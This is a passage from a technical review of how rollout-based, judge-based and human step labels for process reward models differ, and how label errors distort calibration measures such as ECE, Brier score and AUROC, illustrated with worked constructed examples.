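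OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and then searches those rollouts for errors, so one set of rollouts yields many labels. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Binary search over 16 steps reduces the work only by a factor of four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

Two features make these labels awkward for testing calibration. First, the method favours searching rollouts that reach a wrong answer from a partial solution with a high success rate. Like the high-scoring wrong solutions in PRM800K, these are cases where a model is especially likely to be overconfident. Second, the method cuts solutions into about 16 pieces by length, so a model that states its confidence at the end of each paragraph won't have a confidence for each piece.

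Other papers save rollouts in different ways. Ding and colleagues found tree search inefficient at large scale, so they label steps in order until they reach one from which every rollout fails. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) keeps the binary search but chooses its starting point based on the question's difficulty. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) varies the number of rollouts by step, using more where the estimate is uncertain. Varying $N$ doesn't bias the average of soft labels if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the results so far, but it makes hard labels more likely to be positive at steps with more rollouts.

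### What rollouts cost

Yang and colleagues applied the full procedure to models that reason at length. Labelling nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or a little over 80 seconds of processor time per step. Ding and colleagues needed only 374.5 processor hours for 197,000 samples. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the models and solutions differ, but the length of the reasoning greatly affects the processor time needed.

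Longer solutions take more tokens to label because they have more steps and longer rollouts. In Yang and colleagues' data, solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, average 25.8 steps and 12,908 tokens. If the average rollout is half as long as the whole solution, labelling one of these solutions with $N = 8$ takes about 1.3 million tokens. Labelling one of their MATH solutions, which average 13.1 steps and 5,376 tokens, takes about 0.28 million.

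Sampling continuations for an agent requires running whole sequences of actions. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used an average of 331 continuations per attempt to find where the agent went wrong, about 55 of them only to check judge models' verdicts.

### Counts instead of point values

A soft label of 0.5 can stand for one success in two rollouts or eight in 16. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* proposes keeping the count $K$ and the number of rollouts $N$, and treating $K$ as a draw from a binomial distribution with an unknown success rate $q$. The paper's process reward model, BetaPRM, predicts a Beta distribution for $q$ instead of a single number. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model is sure of that score. With $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$,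 the probability of observing $K$ successes is

$$p(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. Training raises this probability for the observed counts.

For example, a model that puts all its probability on $q = 0.5$ gives eight successes in 16 a probability of 0.196 and two successes a probability of 0.002. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all values of $q$ gives each count from 0 to 16 the same probability, 0.059. Certainty therefore gives the observed count a higher probability if it is eight and a much lower one if it is two, so certainty is rewarded only where the model's predictions tend to hold.

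The paper criticises ordinary training on soft labels for treating $K/N$ as if it were the true success rate. This is only partly fair. For a model that predicts a single number $p$, the binomial log-likelihood is

$$K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p) + \text{constant},$$

which is $N$ times the usual objective on soft labels. If $N$ is the same for every step, the two lead to the same predictions. What BetaPRM adds is the concentration, which lets it express how unsure it is of its own estimate.

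The researchers trained versions of BetaPRM from four base models on VisualPRM400K and used them to choose the best of 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen solutions were correct 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than those chosen using models trained on $K/N$. The researchers also used the concentration to stop generating solutions once one was reliably ahead, which used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16.

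These gains show that the concentration helps in choosing solutions, but they don't show that it is calibrated. One part of the training objective lowers $\kappa$ whenever $\mu$ differs from $K/N$, and with 16 rollouts the two will usually differ even if $\mu$ is exactly right. The four models' ability to detect invalid steps also hardly changed, with F1 scores against human labels changing by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. Modelling the counts deals with sampling error in the success rate, but an invalid step still has a high success rate if the completer often recovers from it.

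## Where rollout labels and human labels disagree

*ProcessBench* records where experts found the first error in each of its 3,400 solutions, so researchers can use it to check rollout labels. Ding and colleagues did this while developing SCAN, their labelling method. They used four small open models as completers: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer wrote eight rollouts per step. They counted the first step from which all eight failed as the first error, and a solution with no such step as correct.

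The rollout labels differed from the expert labels 56.2% of the time with the 8B Llama model as the completer and 51.8% of the time with the 7B Qwen model. Some mismatches may occur because it is unclear where an error begins, since human annotators often choose neighbouring steps too. But *ProcessBench* kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, so most of the mismatches are probably errors in the rollout labels.

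### Errors placed too early or too late

Rollouts place the error too early when the completer fails to finish a sound partial solution. Ding and colleagues call this underestimation, because the labels understate how much of the solution is correct. Suppose five valid steps precede the first mistake and the completer has a success rate of 0.2 after each. All eight rollouts from a given step fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so the chance that this happens at least once in the five steps is about 60%. With a success rate of 0.8, it would almost never happen.

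Rollouts place the error too late when the completer repairs a mistake, which is called overestimation. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution correctly writes $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$ but then factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this false step, gets fractions for $x$ and $y$, and reaches a wrong answer. A strong completer uses the fact that $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers, tries 133 × 1 and 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205. If these rollouts are typical, the false step gets a hard label of 0 from the weak completer and 1 from the strong one. The strong completer may fail only after further mistakes, and its rollouts then place the error at that later step.

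To find out when each problem occurs, Ding and colleagues had every completer attempt each question 16 times from scratch. They call the share of correct answers the completer's "self-confidence", although it is a measured success rate rather than a stated confidence. Errors placed too early were mostly on questions that the completer rarely solved. For the 7B Qwen model, errors placed too late were mostly on questions that it usually solved, which fits its stronger ability to correct mistakes. For the 8B Llama model, errors placed too late were spread more evenly across success rates.

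Exact matches between rollout labels and expert labels were most common on questions that the completer usually solved. When the rollout labels on these questions marked an error at the wrong step, that step tended to be too late, and small differences were more common than large ones.

Solutions that reach the right answer through a false step are especially hard to label with rollouts. *ProcessBench* contains 521 of these, about 15% of the set. In each one, the original model's own continuation from the false step has already reached the right answer. Ding and colleagues found that when rollouts detected no error, the solution was less likely to contain one if the completer solved the question at least 75% of the time. But solutions that reach the right answer to an easy question rarely contain an invalid step, so this doesn't necessarily mean that rollouts are better at detecting errors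 on easy questions.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the question

Ding and colleagues reduce underestimation mainly by leaving out questions that the completer rarely solves. They also change the labels near the error that the rollouts find. Steps more than two places before it keep their hard label of 1. For the other steps up to the error, they divide the soft label by $q_0$, the completer's success rate on the bare question:

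$$\hat{y}_i = \min\left(\frac{y_i^{\text{soft}}}{q_0},\; 1\right)$$

Dividing a completer's success rate after a step by its success rate before the step is meant to give the step the same label whichever completer is used. Suppose a weak completer solves a question 20% of the time, both from scratch and after a valid opening step, and a strong completer solves it 80% of the time in both cases. The step's soft label is 0.2 with the weak completer and 0.8 with the strong one, but after the division it is 1 with either.

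If the completer wrote the solution itself, as it did for SCAN's training data, the ratio shows how a first step compares with the others the completer might have written. This is because the completer's success rate on the question is the average of its success rates after all the first steps it might write. If half of these steps are valid, with a success rate of 0.7, and half are invalid, with a success rate of 0.1, the average is 0.4. The ratio is then 1.75 for valid steps, which the formula caps at 1, and 0.25 for invalid ones.

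But dividing by the success rate on the bare question doesn't correct the label of a valid step from which every rollout failed, because the result is still zero. It also misses an error that the completer always repairs. If the success rate is 0.9 both on the bare question and after the false step, the corrected label is 1. It can also miss mistakes late in a hard problem. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.2, rises to 0.9 after several good steps, and falls to 0.3 after a false one. The false step has removed two-thirds of the chance of success, but the ratio to the starting value is 1.5, so its label is also 1.

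With the full method, the mismatch rate fell to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. Leaving out hard questions probably accounts for much of the drop. It would also explain why the Qwen model, which had the lower rate before, now has the higher one, since many of its errors are on questions that are easy for it, and the method keeps those questions.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* uses a similar ratio, which it calls the step's contribution, and labels a step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. To choose this threshold, the researchers compared the ratio with human labels for 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that the labellers had rejected still had successful rollouts, so the usual hard label would have marked them correct. The share of valid steps rose with the ratio. The paper reports that any threshold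 between 0 and 1 separates valid from invalid steps better than the usual hard label does, but that cost prevented a full study of the choice.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they raised the share of successful rollouts needed for a positive label from one in eight to seven in eight, the process reward models trained on the labels got worse. However, they used the same threshold for every question. Requiring four successes in eight rejects most valid steps in a problem that the completer solves 20% of the time, whereas a contribution threshold of 0.5 only requires a success rate above 10% on that problem. They also measured the performance of trained models rather than agreement with human labels.

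Comparing each step with the one before it would catch the late mistake described above, where the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) appears to do this for models that write software tests. When the researchers checked 450 of the step labels by hand, they changed 46, or 10.2%. The true error rate may be higher, because they could see each automatic label while checking it.

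### Labels on which two completers agree

Weak completers tend to reject valid steps and strong ones tend to accept invalid steps, so a label that both give is more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Athena* on solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight rollouts per step. Hard labels matched the human labels on 78.2% of steps with the weak completer, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and on 83.4% with the strong one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On the steps where the two completers agreed, 94.1% of their labels matched the human ones. The figure was 82.3% for a pair of weak completers and 85.6% for a pair of strong ones.

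These figures also show how many steps the filter discards. When two yes-or-no labels differ, exactly one of them is right. If the completers agree on a share $k$ of the steps, then

$$0.782 + 0.834 = 2(0.941)k + (1-k),$$

which gives $k \approx 0.70$. The same calculation for the two strong models gives 0.96. Strong completers mostly make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. A weak and a strong completer disagree on about 30% of steps, and discarding these removes most of the wrong labels.

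The accuracies of the single completers are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues report that 12% of the labels in PRM800K are negative, so a program that marked every step correct would be right 88% of the time across the whole dataset, if neutral counts as correct. Differences in the mix of valid and invalid steps may help explain why Xie and colleagues found much lower accuracies for hard labels on another part of PRM800K.

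The filter is much less useful if the strong completer is a model that reasons at length before answering. When Wang and colleagues tried one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 98% of the steps were labeled correct. The model usually recovered even when the steps it was given were wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) speculates that recovery is especially likely when a step is invalid only because earlier steps are missing or out of order, since a strong model can reconstruct them. If so, better completers will make hard labels less informative about validity.

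### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues try to remove overestimation by using a judge model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With a 14B judge, the accuracy of hard labels rose from 61–67% to 67–71% across seven completers.

About three labels in ten were therefore still wrong. One reason is that the judge doesn't correct the label of a valid step when the completer fails from it. The judge may also miss errors that the completer repairs without saying so, such as when it reads 12 × 5 = 50 and uses 60 in the next line.

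Their next stage uses the process reward model to clean the labels. After training, the model scores every step again, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set margin. They repeated this three times, with margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They measured the results with the *ProcessBench* F1 score, which combines the share of erroneous solutions in which a model finds the exact first error with the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score was 30.4 with ordinary hard labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections, and 57.4 after relabelling.

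Two of their examples show the effect on single steps. One solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on ordinary hard labels scored this step at 88.9%, and the final model scored it at 35.8%. In the other example, a solution correctly converts 212 from base three to 23. The hard-label model scored that step at 40.3%, and the final model scored it at 89.1%.

### Rollouts and a judge on the same solutions

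Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team compared label sources by training a process reward model on each. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge analysed each solution paragraph by paragraph and stopped at the first error. They also trained a model on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

The table gives *ProcessBench* F1 scores for the four groups of problems and the average of those scores. The last column shows how often each model picked a correct answer from eight attempts, averaged over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

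| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels gave the best F1 score on the easy GSM8K problems and by far the worst on the two Olympiad-level sets. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions. Underestimation would produce this result, because completers often fail from valid steps in hard problems. The model trained on judge labels accepted 97.1% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 24.7% of the erroneous ones.

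The team then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. This filter doesn't show which source was wrong in the other 60%, and agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right. For example, if a solution reaches the right answer through a subtle mistake, the judge may overlook the mistake while the rollouts still succeed.

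Training on the filtered data gave much better results on *ProcessBench* than training on all the rollout labels, but about the same as training on all the judge labels. The filter reduced the data needed but did not improve on the judge. Better rollout labels can still help. Ding and colleagues combined SCAN with labels from a different judge, QwQ-32B, and reached an F1 score of 60.8, compared with 52.5 for ordinary rollout labels and the same judge.

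In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels with the initial 3 million samples, but hard labels did substantially better after the filter reduced the data to 1.5 million. Their argument, which applies only to models meant to judge validity, is that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 for a valid step blurs the distinction.

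### Why the order reverses for the best of eight

In the best-of-eight test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight solutions to a problem and a process reward model picks one. The model trained on rollout labels does best, followed by the one trained on judge labels and then the one trained on human labels, the reverse of their order by average F1. None of the three models beat choosing the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

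Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the test checking only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through a false step counts as a success, so a model that rejects it for the false step can lose a point. Models trained on rollouts rarely reject such solutions. *ProcessBench* includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

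This explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weak evidence. The gap between rollout and human labels is only one percentage point, and more than two-thirds of it comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The ranking may also depend on how the step scores are combined. The test multiplied them, but using the lowest step score instead raises the human-trained model's result from 64.9% to 65.6%.

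Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are valid. By the chain rule, the product is then the probability that the whole solution is valid. But a score trained on rollouts estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly from that point, so the scores for successive steps are repeated forecasts of the same event. If a five-step solution has an 80% chance of success after every step, the product is about 0.33, although the latest forecast is still 0.8. For a ten-step solution with the same forecasts, the product is about 0.11, so multiplication also penalises length.

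Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score for models trained on rollouts, because it takes the whole solution into account. Their results support this for some models but not others. For the Qwen model trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the last score gave 65.4% and the product of the step scores 64.3%. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, also trained on rollouts, the last score gave 63.1% and the product 64.9%. Using only the last score also makes the model less useful for judging the process, because once the solution includes a final answer, a forecast of success only judges whether that answer is right.

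### What a trained model reveals about its labels

These comparisons are only indirect evidence of which labels are most accurate, because they score models trained on the labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the Qwen team's judge, had an F1 score of 61.2 when used directly on *ProcessBench*, but the 7B model trained on its labels scored only 46.5. A trained model's low score can therefore come from its size or training data as well as from wrong labels.

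The comparison between rollouts and the judge uses the same solutions, whereas PRM800K has different problems, solutions from a different model, and fewer samples. *ProcessBench* also uses human judgements of the first error, so a model trained on PRM800K has learned a similar definition of a mistake. The model's higher score is good evidence that human labels teach a model to find the errors humans mark, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

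Noisy labels can also produce a good model. Ding and colleagues trained one on 197,000 samples labeled by SCAN without a judge. Its average F1 score was 59.1, slightly higher than the 56.5 of a model trained on PRM800K. The advantage came mainly from GSM8K, where it scored 80.9 against 68.2. It scored lower on OlympiadBench, with 45.9 against 50.7.

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on about 5,000 samples with filtered labels picked the right answer for 75.2% of the problems on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, compared with 75.5% for a model trained on about 300,000 samples with ordinary rollout labels. Either set of labels would look adequate from this result alone, although the larger one presumably has far more errors.

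Training can average out random errors in labels, but a calibration test compares confidence with the labels directly. If rollout labels systematically reject valid steps in hard problems, more data won't remove that bias. Comparisons of rollout labels with human labels, like those by Ding and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, are therefore more relevant to calibration than the performance of models trained on rollout labels.

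### The case for rollout labels

Researchers who use rollouts can reply that many of these mismatches are not errors. Math-Shepherd defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and rollouts measure that potential. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) treats validity and usefulness as separate criteria and describes the chance of success as one way to measure usefulness. By Math-Shepherd's definition, a false step does little harm if the completer reliably corrects it, and a valid step deserves a low score if it rarely leads to the right answer.

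*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the success rate of continuations to define the step at which a long solution fails. It uses this definition because models often revise earlier work, so checking each step's validity can flag the wrong step. For example, a model might make an error in step 3, correct it in step 9, and commit to a hopeless approach in step 20. Human labels for the first error would point to step 3, but the solution failed at step 20.

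Zhang and colleagues criticize rollout labels but still see a use for models that predict success. A search program must choose which partial solution to continue, and the one whose last step is most likely to be valid may not lead to a correct answer. They suggest combining scores for step validity with predictions of success.

This defence doesn't cover every mismatch. Suppose a completer has a success rate of 0.2 after a valid step, but all eight rollouts fail. The label of 0 is wrong about the step's validity and understates the success rate. More rollouts would correct it. In the problem about squares that differ by 133, more rollouts from the strong completer would only confirm that it can recover from the false factorisation. The label of 1 correctly reflects that completer's ability to finish, even though the step is invalid. A weaker model that wrote the same false step may be unable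 to recover, so the label isn't a reliable measure of that model's chance of success.

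## One set of confidences scored against three labels

Errors in rollout labels carry over into any calibration score computed from them. A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Its numbers are invented, so the validity and success rate of every step are known exactly, which is not the case for real solutions.

A model writes 1,000 steps and states 95% confidence after each one. Of these steps, 850 are valid. A completer writes eight rollouts from each step, with a success rate of 0.7 after valid steps and 0.1 after invalid ones.

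Annotators who make no mistakes mark 850 steps correct. Accuracy is 85%, so the model is overconfident by 10 points. Its ECE is also 10 points, because all the confidences fall in one bin.

With hard rollout labels, a valid step gets a 0 only if all eight rollouts fail, which happens with probability $0.3^8 \approx 0.00007$, so nearly all 850 valid steps get a 1. An invalid step gets a 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, so about 85 of the 150 invalid steps do too. Accuracy is then 93.5%, and the gap shrinks to 1.5 points. The soft labels average $0.85 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.61$, which leaves a gap of 34 points.

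The right half of the table repeats the calculation for problems so hard that the completer's success rate is only 0.1 whether or not the step is valid.

| Label | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Brier score | Accuracy, hard problems | Gap, hard problems | Brier score, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 10 | 0.138 | 85% | 10 | 0.138 |
| Hard rollout | 93.5% | 1.5 | 0.061 | 57% | 38 | 0.390 |
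| Soft rollout | 61% | 34 | 0.186 | 10% | 85 | 0.734 |

Hard labels hide most of the model's overconfidence about validity on the easier problems and overstate it by 28 points on the harder ones. A test set with both kinds of problem can therefore give the right gap by accident. If 23% of the steps came from the harder problems, hard labels would put accuracy at exactly 85%, although about 17% of the individual labels would be wrong.

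### The rule behind the table

Let $v$ be the share of steps that are valid, $s$ the share of valid steps that get a "correct" label, and $f$ the share of invalid steps that get one. Then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = s\,v + f\,(1-v).$$

Perfect human labels have $s = 1$ and $f = 0$. The hard labels have $s \approx 1$ and $f = 0.57$ on the easier problems, and $s = f = 0.57$ on the hard problems. Soft labels follow the same rule if $s$ and $f$ are the average labels of valid and invalid steps, which are 0.7 and 0.1.

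Subtracting $v$ from observed accuracy gives the distortion, $f(1-v) - (1-s)v$. Observed accuracy is too high when more invalid steps pass than valid steps fail, and too low when the reverse is true. On the easier problems, 85 invalid steps pass and almost no valid ones fail, while on the hard problems, 85 invalid steps also pass but 366 valid ones fail.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive this relation for annotators in medicine and crowdsourcing. They write it as $f + (s-f)v$ and apply it separately at each level of confidence, which shows that a perfectly calibrated model will usually look miscalibrated. With the rates from the easier problems, steps with 95% confidence would have an observed accuracy of 98%, and steps with 20% confidence would have an observed accuracy of 66%. The model would look underconfident by 3 points at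 95% confidence and by 46 points at 20%, where a system would be deciding whether to go back. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong accuracy more precise.

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the relation can be reversed:

$$v = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - f}{s - f}.$$

In the constructed case, this recovers 85% from 93.5%. Hanada and Futami use the same idea to correct ECE and to recalibrate models. In one test with models trained on census income data, they simulated annotators who made mistakes. The models' average ECE, measured against the original labels, was 6.6 points. Recalibrating to the averaged noisy labels raised it to 9.2, and recalibrating to corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. On another data set, however, correcting the labels and then rescaling the confidences with a single parameter made ECE worse.

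They also tried labels that real people had given to images. Recalibrating to the raw labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 2.8 points to 0.45, but raised the ECE measured against the reference labels. Recalibrating the constructed model to hard rollout labels on the hard problems would have the same effect. Its 95% confidence would become 57%, which would bring the measured ECE to zero but leave the model underconfident about validity by 28 points.

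Finding $s$ and $f$ is the difficult part. Hanada and Futami can estimate them without true labels if at least three annotators label each example and make their mistakes independently. Three completers wouldn't qualify, since they tend to fail on the same hard problems. Alternatively, people can label some of the steps. Estimating $f$ with a standard error of 5 points takes about 100 invalid steps, or 650 steps in all if 15% are invalid. But those 650 human labels alone would give the valid share with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the correction is only worthwhile if the same rates can be applied to a much larger set of steps.

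### Squared error against a soft label

The Brier scores in the last row of the table combine the model's error with sampling error in the labels. For a step with confidence $c$ and success rate $q$, the expected score is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)/N$. This follows from squaring the difference between the confidence and the soft label $y$, written as $c - y = (c - q) + (q - y)$. The cross term $2(c-q)(q-y)$ averages to zero because $y$ equals $q$ on average, and $(q-y)^2$ averages to the sampling variance, $q(1-q)/N$.

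In the constructed case, the second term contributes 0.024 of the 0.186 score. With the same confidences, the score would be 0.354 with one rollout per step instead of eight, and 0.162 with unlimited rollouts.

The first term is smallest when the confidence equals the success rate, so the score penalises a model for being right about validity. A model that gave 100% to every valid step and 0% to every invalid one would score a perfect 0 against human labels but 0.102 against soft labels. Giving them 70% and 10% instead would improve the soft-label score to 0.024 and worsen the human-label score to 0.078.

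The success rate in the formula also depends on the completer. Suppose the model that wrote the steps is weaker than the completer and succeeds only half the time after a valid step. Its 95% confidence would then be 51 points above its own chance of success, rather than 34 points above the completer's. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits a reward model's error into the error about the completer that made the labels and the difference between that completer and the model in use. Here the two parts are 34 and 17 points.

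### AUROC under label error

If every confidence is 95%, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the labels are. To see how label errors affect AUROC, suppose instead that the confidences vary and have an AUROC of 0.80 against true validity.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of invalid steps among those labelled correct, and $\beta$ the share of valid steps among those labelled wrong. Now draw one step from each labelled group. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ both labels are right, and the chance that the first step has the higher confidence is the true AUROC, $A$. With probability $\alpha\beta$ both are wrong, and the chance is $1-A$. Otherwise the two steps are both valid or both invalid, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

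$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A - 0.5).$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent formula, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives the same relation as a special case of a result about training. Both assume that label errors are unrelated to confidence among steps of the same validity. If that holds and $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 but can't change which of two models ranks the same steps better.

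$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are easy to miscalculate because they are fractions of the steps given each label, not of the invalid or valid steps. On the easier problems, 57% of invalid steps get a positive hard label, but those 85 steps are among 935 labelled correct, so $\alpha$ is only 0.09. Since $\beta$ is close to zero, AUROC only falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Human labels that look careful can lower AUROC more. If annotators mislabel 5% of steps at random, 42.5 of the 185 steps labelled as wrong are actually valid, so $\beta$ is 0.23 and AUROC falls to 0.73.

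On the hard problems, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\beta$ is 0.85. They sum to 1, so the observed AUROC is 0.5 for every model. Menon and colleagues point out that learning is impossible in this case because the two labelled groups have the same make-up. The correction for accuracy also fails, because $s - f$ is zero.

### When label errors depend on confidence

The assumption that label errors are unrelated to confidence is doubtful for rollouts, because completers fail more often on hard problems, where a model with any self-knowledge will also be less confident. A second constructed case shows the problem this can cause.

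Of 1,000 steps, half come from easy problems and half from hard ones. The model's confidence is 95% on the easy problems, where 95% of steps are valid, and 75% on the hard problems, where 75% are valid. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated for validity, with an AUROC of 0.70. The success rate is 0.7 after valid steps on easy problems and 0.1 after all other steps, again with eight rollouts.

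Hard labels give accuracies of 98% and 57%, so the model looks slightly underconfident on easy problems and overconfident by 18 points on hard ones. Its observed AUROC is 0.79, higher than both the true value and the 0.53 the formula would have predicted. Many of the steps wrongly labelled 0 come from hard problems, where confidence is lower, so the label errors make the ranking look better than it is.

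The correction for accuracy fails even more clearly. Over all 1,000 steps, $s$ is 0.81 and $f$ is 0.57. With these values, the reversed formula gives a valid share of 170% for the steps with 95% confidence and 0% for the steps with 75% confidence.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy for classifiers tested on noisy labels. It estimates the average label noise within each bin, which is much easier than deciding which individual labels are wrong. With separate rates for each bin, the formula correctly returns 95% for the easy problems. It can't return a value for the hard problems, where valid and invalid steps get positive labels equally often.

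### The share of wrong steps

The share of valid steps in the test set can matter as much as the source of the labels. If the first constructed case had 500 valid steps instead of 850, the gap would rise from 10 to 45 points with human labels, from 1.5 to 16.5 with hard labels, and from 34 to 55 with soft labels. The hard-label gap changes least because replacing a valid step with an invalid one often leaves the hard label unchanged.

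AUROC is independent of the base rate only when the labels are error-free. With hard labels, the change would lower AUROC from 0.77 to 0.69, because mislabelled invalid steps would make up 36% of the group labelled correct instead of 9%.

Researchers often choose problems for other reasons and change this share as a side effect. Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that a failure to recover from an error couldn't be explained by the problem being beyond the model's ability. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model that solved most of the problems, this left 170 of 2,830 usable solutions. Across the four models tested, 53% of the solutions in the analysis contain an error. A calibration gap measured on these solutions applies to problems near the edge of a model's ability and will probably overstate the gap on the full set.

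### Steps after the first error

Suppose the 1,000 steps in the first case form 100 solutions of ten steps each, and 30 of them have their first error at step 6. If every step from the first error on is marked wrong, 150 steps are wrong, which gives the 85% accuracy used so far. If labelling stops at the first error, only 880 steps are labelled and 30 of them are wrong, so accuracy is 96.6%. The model is then underconfident by 1.6 points instead of overconfident by 10.

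*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, follows much the same rule as Pandit and colleagues, counting a later step as wrong if it relies on the earlier error. If two of the four later steps in each faulty solution rely on the error, accuracy is 91% and the gap is 4 points.

Rollout labels don't change with these rules, because the completer always continues from everything written so far. The apparent disagreement between human and rollout labels therefore depends on the rule used for the human labels. The hard-label accuracy of 93.5% is 8.5 points above the human figure if every later step is labeled wrong, but only 2.5 points above under the rule in *AudioProcessBench*.

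Marking every later step wrong also puts the wrong steps at the end of solutions, which inflates AUROC. In this example, simply ranking earlier steps as more likely to be correct would give an AUROC of 0.79. Theron found that step number alone gave an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74 on real solutions from the four models. A model whose confidence drifts down as it writes would therefore seem to detect its errors. To remove this effect, Theron computed AUROC separately for each step number and averaged the results.

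Measured calibration also depends on where a step falls in an agent's run. Lin and colleagues measure calibration separately at each checkpoint because pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

### Dropped disputes

Discarding steps with disputed labels skews a test set toward correct steps, because disputes are more common over invalid steps.

Suppose researchers keep only the steps on which the human label and the hard rollout label agree. The accuracy of the remaining steps is

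$$\frac{s\,v}{s\,v + (1-f)(1-v)},$$

which is higher than $v$ whenever $s + f$ is greater than 1. On the easier problems, the filter removes 85 steps, practically all of them invalid. Accuracy rises from 85% to 92.9%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 2.1. On the hard problems, 451 steps go and the gap falls to 6.8. Every remaining label is right in both cases, yet the model looks better calibrated than it is.

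Requiring human annotators to be unanimous has a similar effect. In *ProcessBench*, experts agreed on 59.4% of MATH solutions with an error and 91.9% of those without. If annotators agreed at the same rates on the steps in the constructed case, keeping only unanimous labels would raise accuracy to about 90% and halve the gap.

A small amount of filtering may be justified. Theron dropped 35 of 3,873 solutions, 32 of them because the final answer was wrong but the judge model had found no mistake. Either the judge had missed an error or the answer check was wrong, and labelling every step correct would have been worse than dropping the solutions. These cases made up under 1% of all solutions, but 4% of Phi-4's. Reporting the results twice, once with all the disputed steps counted as correct and once with all of them counted as wrong, would show how much the handling of these steps affects the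 results.

### The missing comparison

A brief literature search found no study that scores the same step confidences against both human and rollout labels. The closest is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), whose model reads a finished solution and assigns a probability to each step being the first error, and to there being no error. On *ProcessBench*, the model had an F1 score of 77.2 for locating the first error, against 72.2 for a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's ECE of 0.074 is for the model's verdicts on final answers, not on single steps.

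Agnihotri and Kapoor also had a small model re-solve problems from the steps flagged in its failed attempts, and compared the results with restarts from random steps. They concluded that the flagged steps were real errors. This experiment resembles a rollout test, but it used different solutions and checked where the errors were, not whether the probabilities were calibrated.

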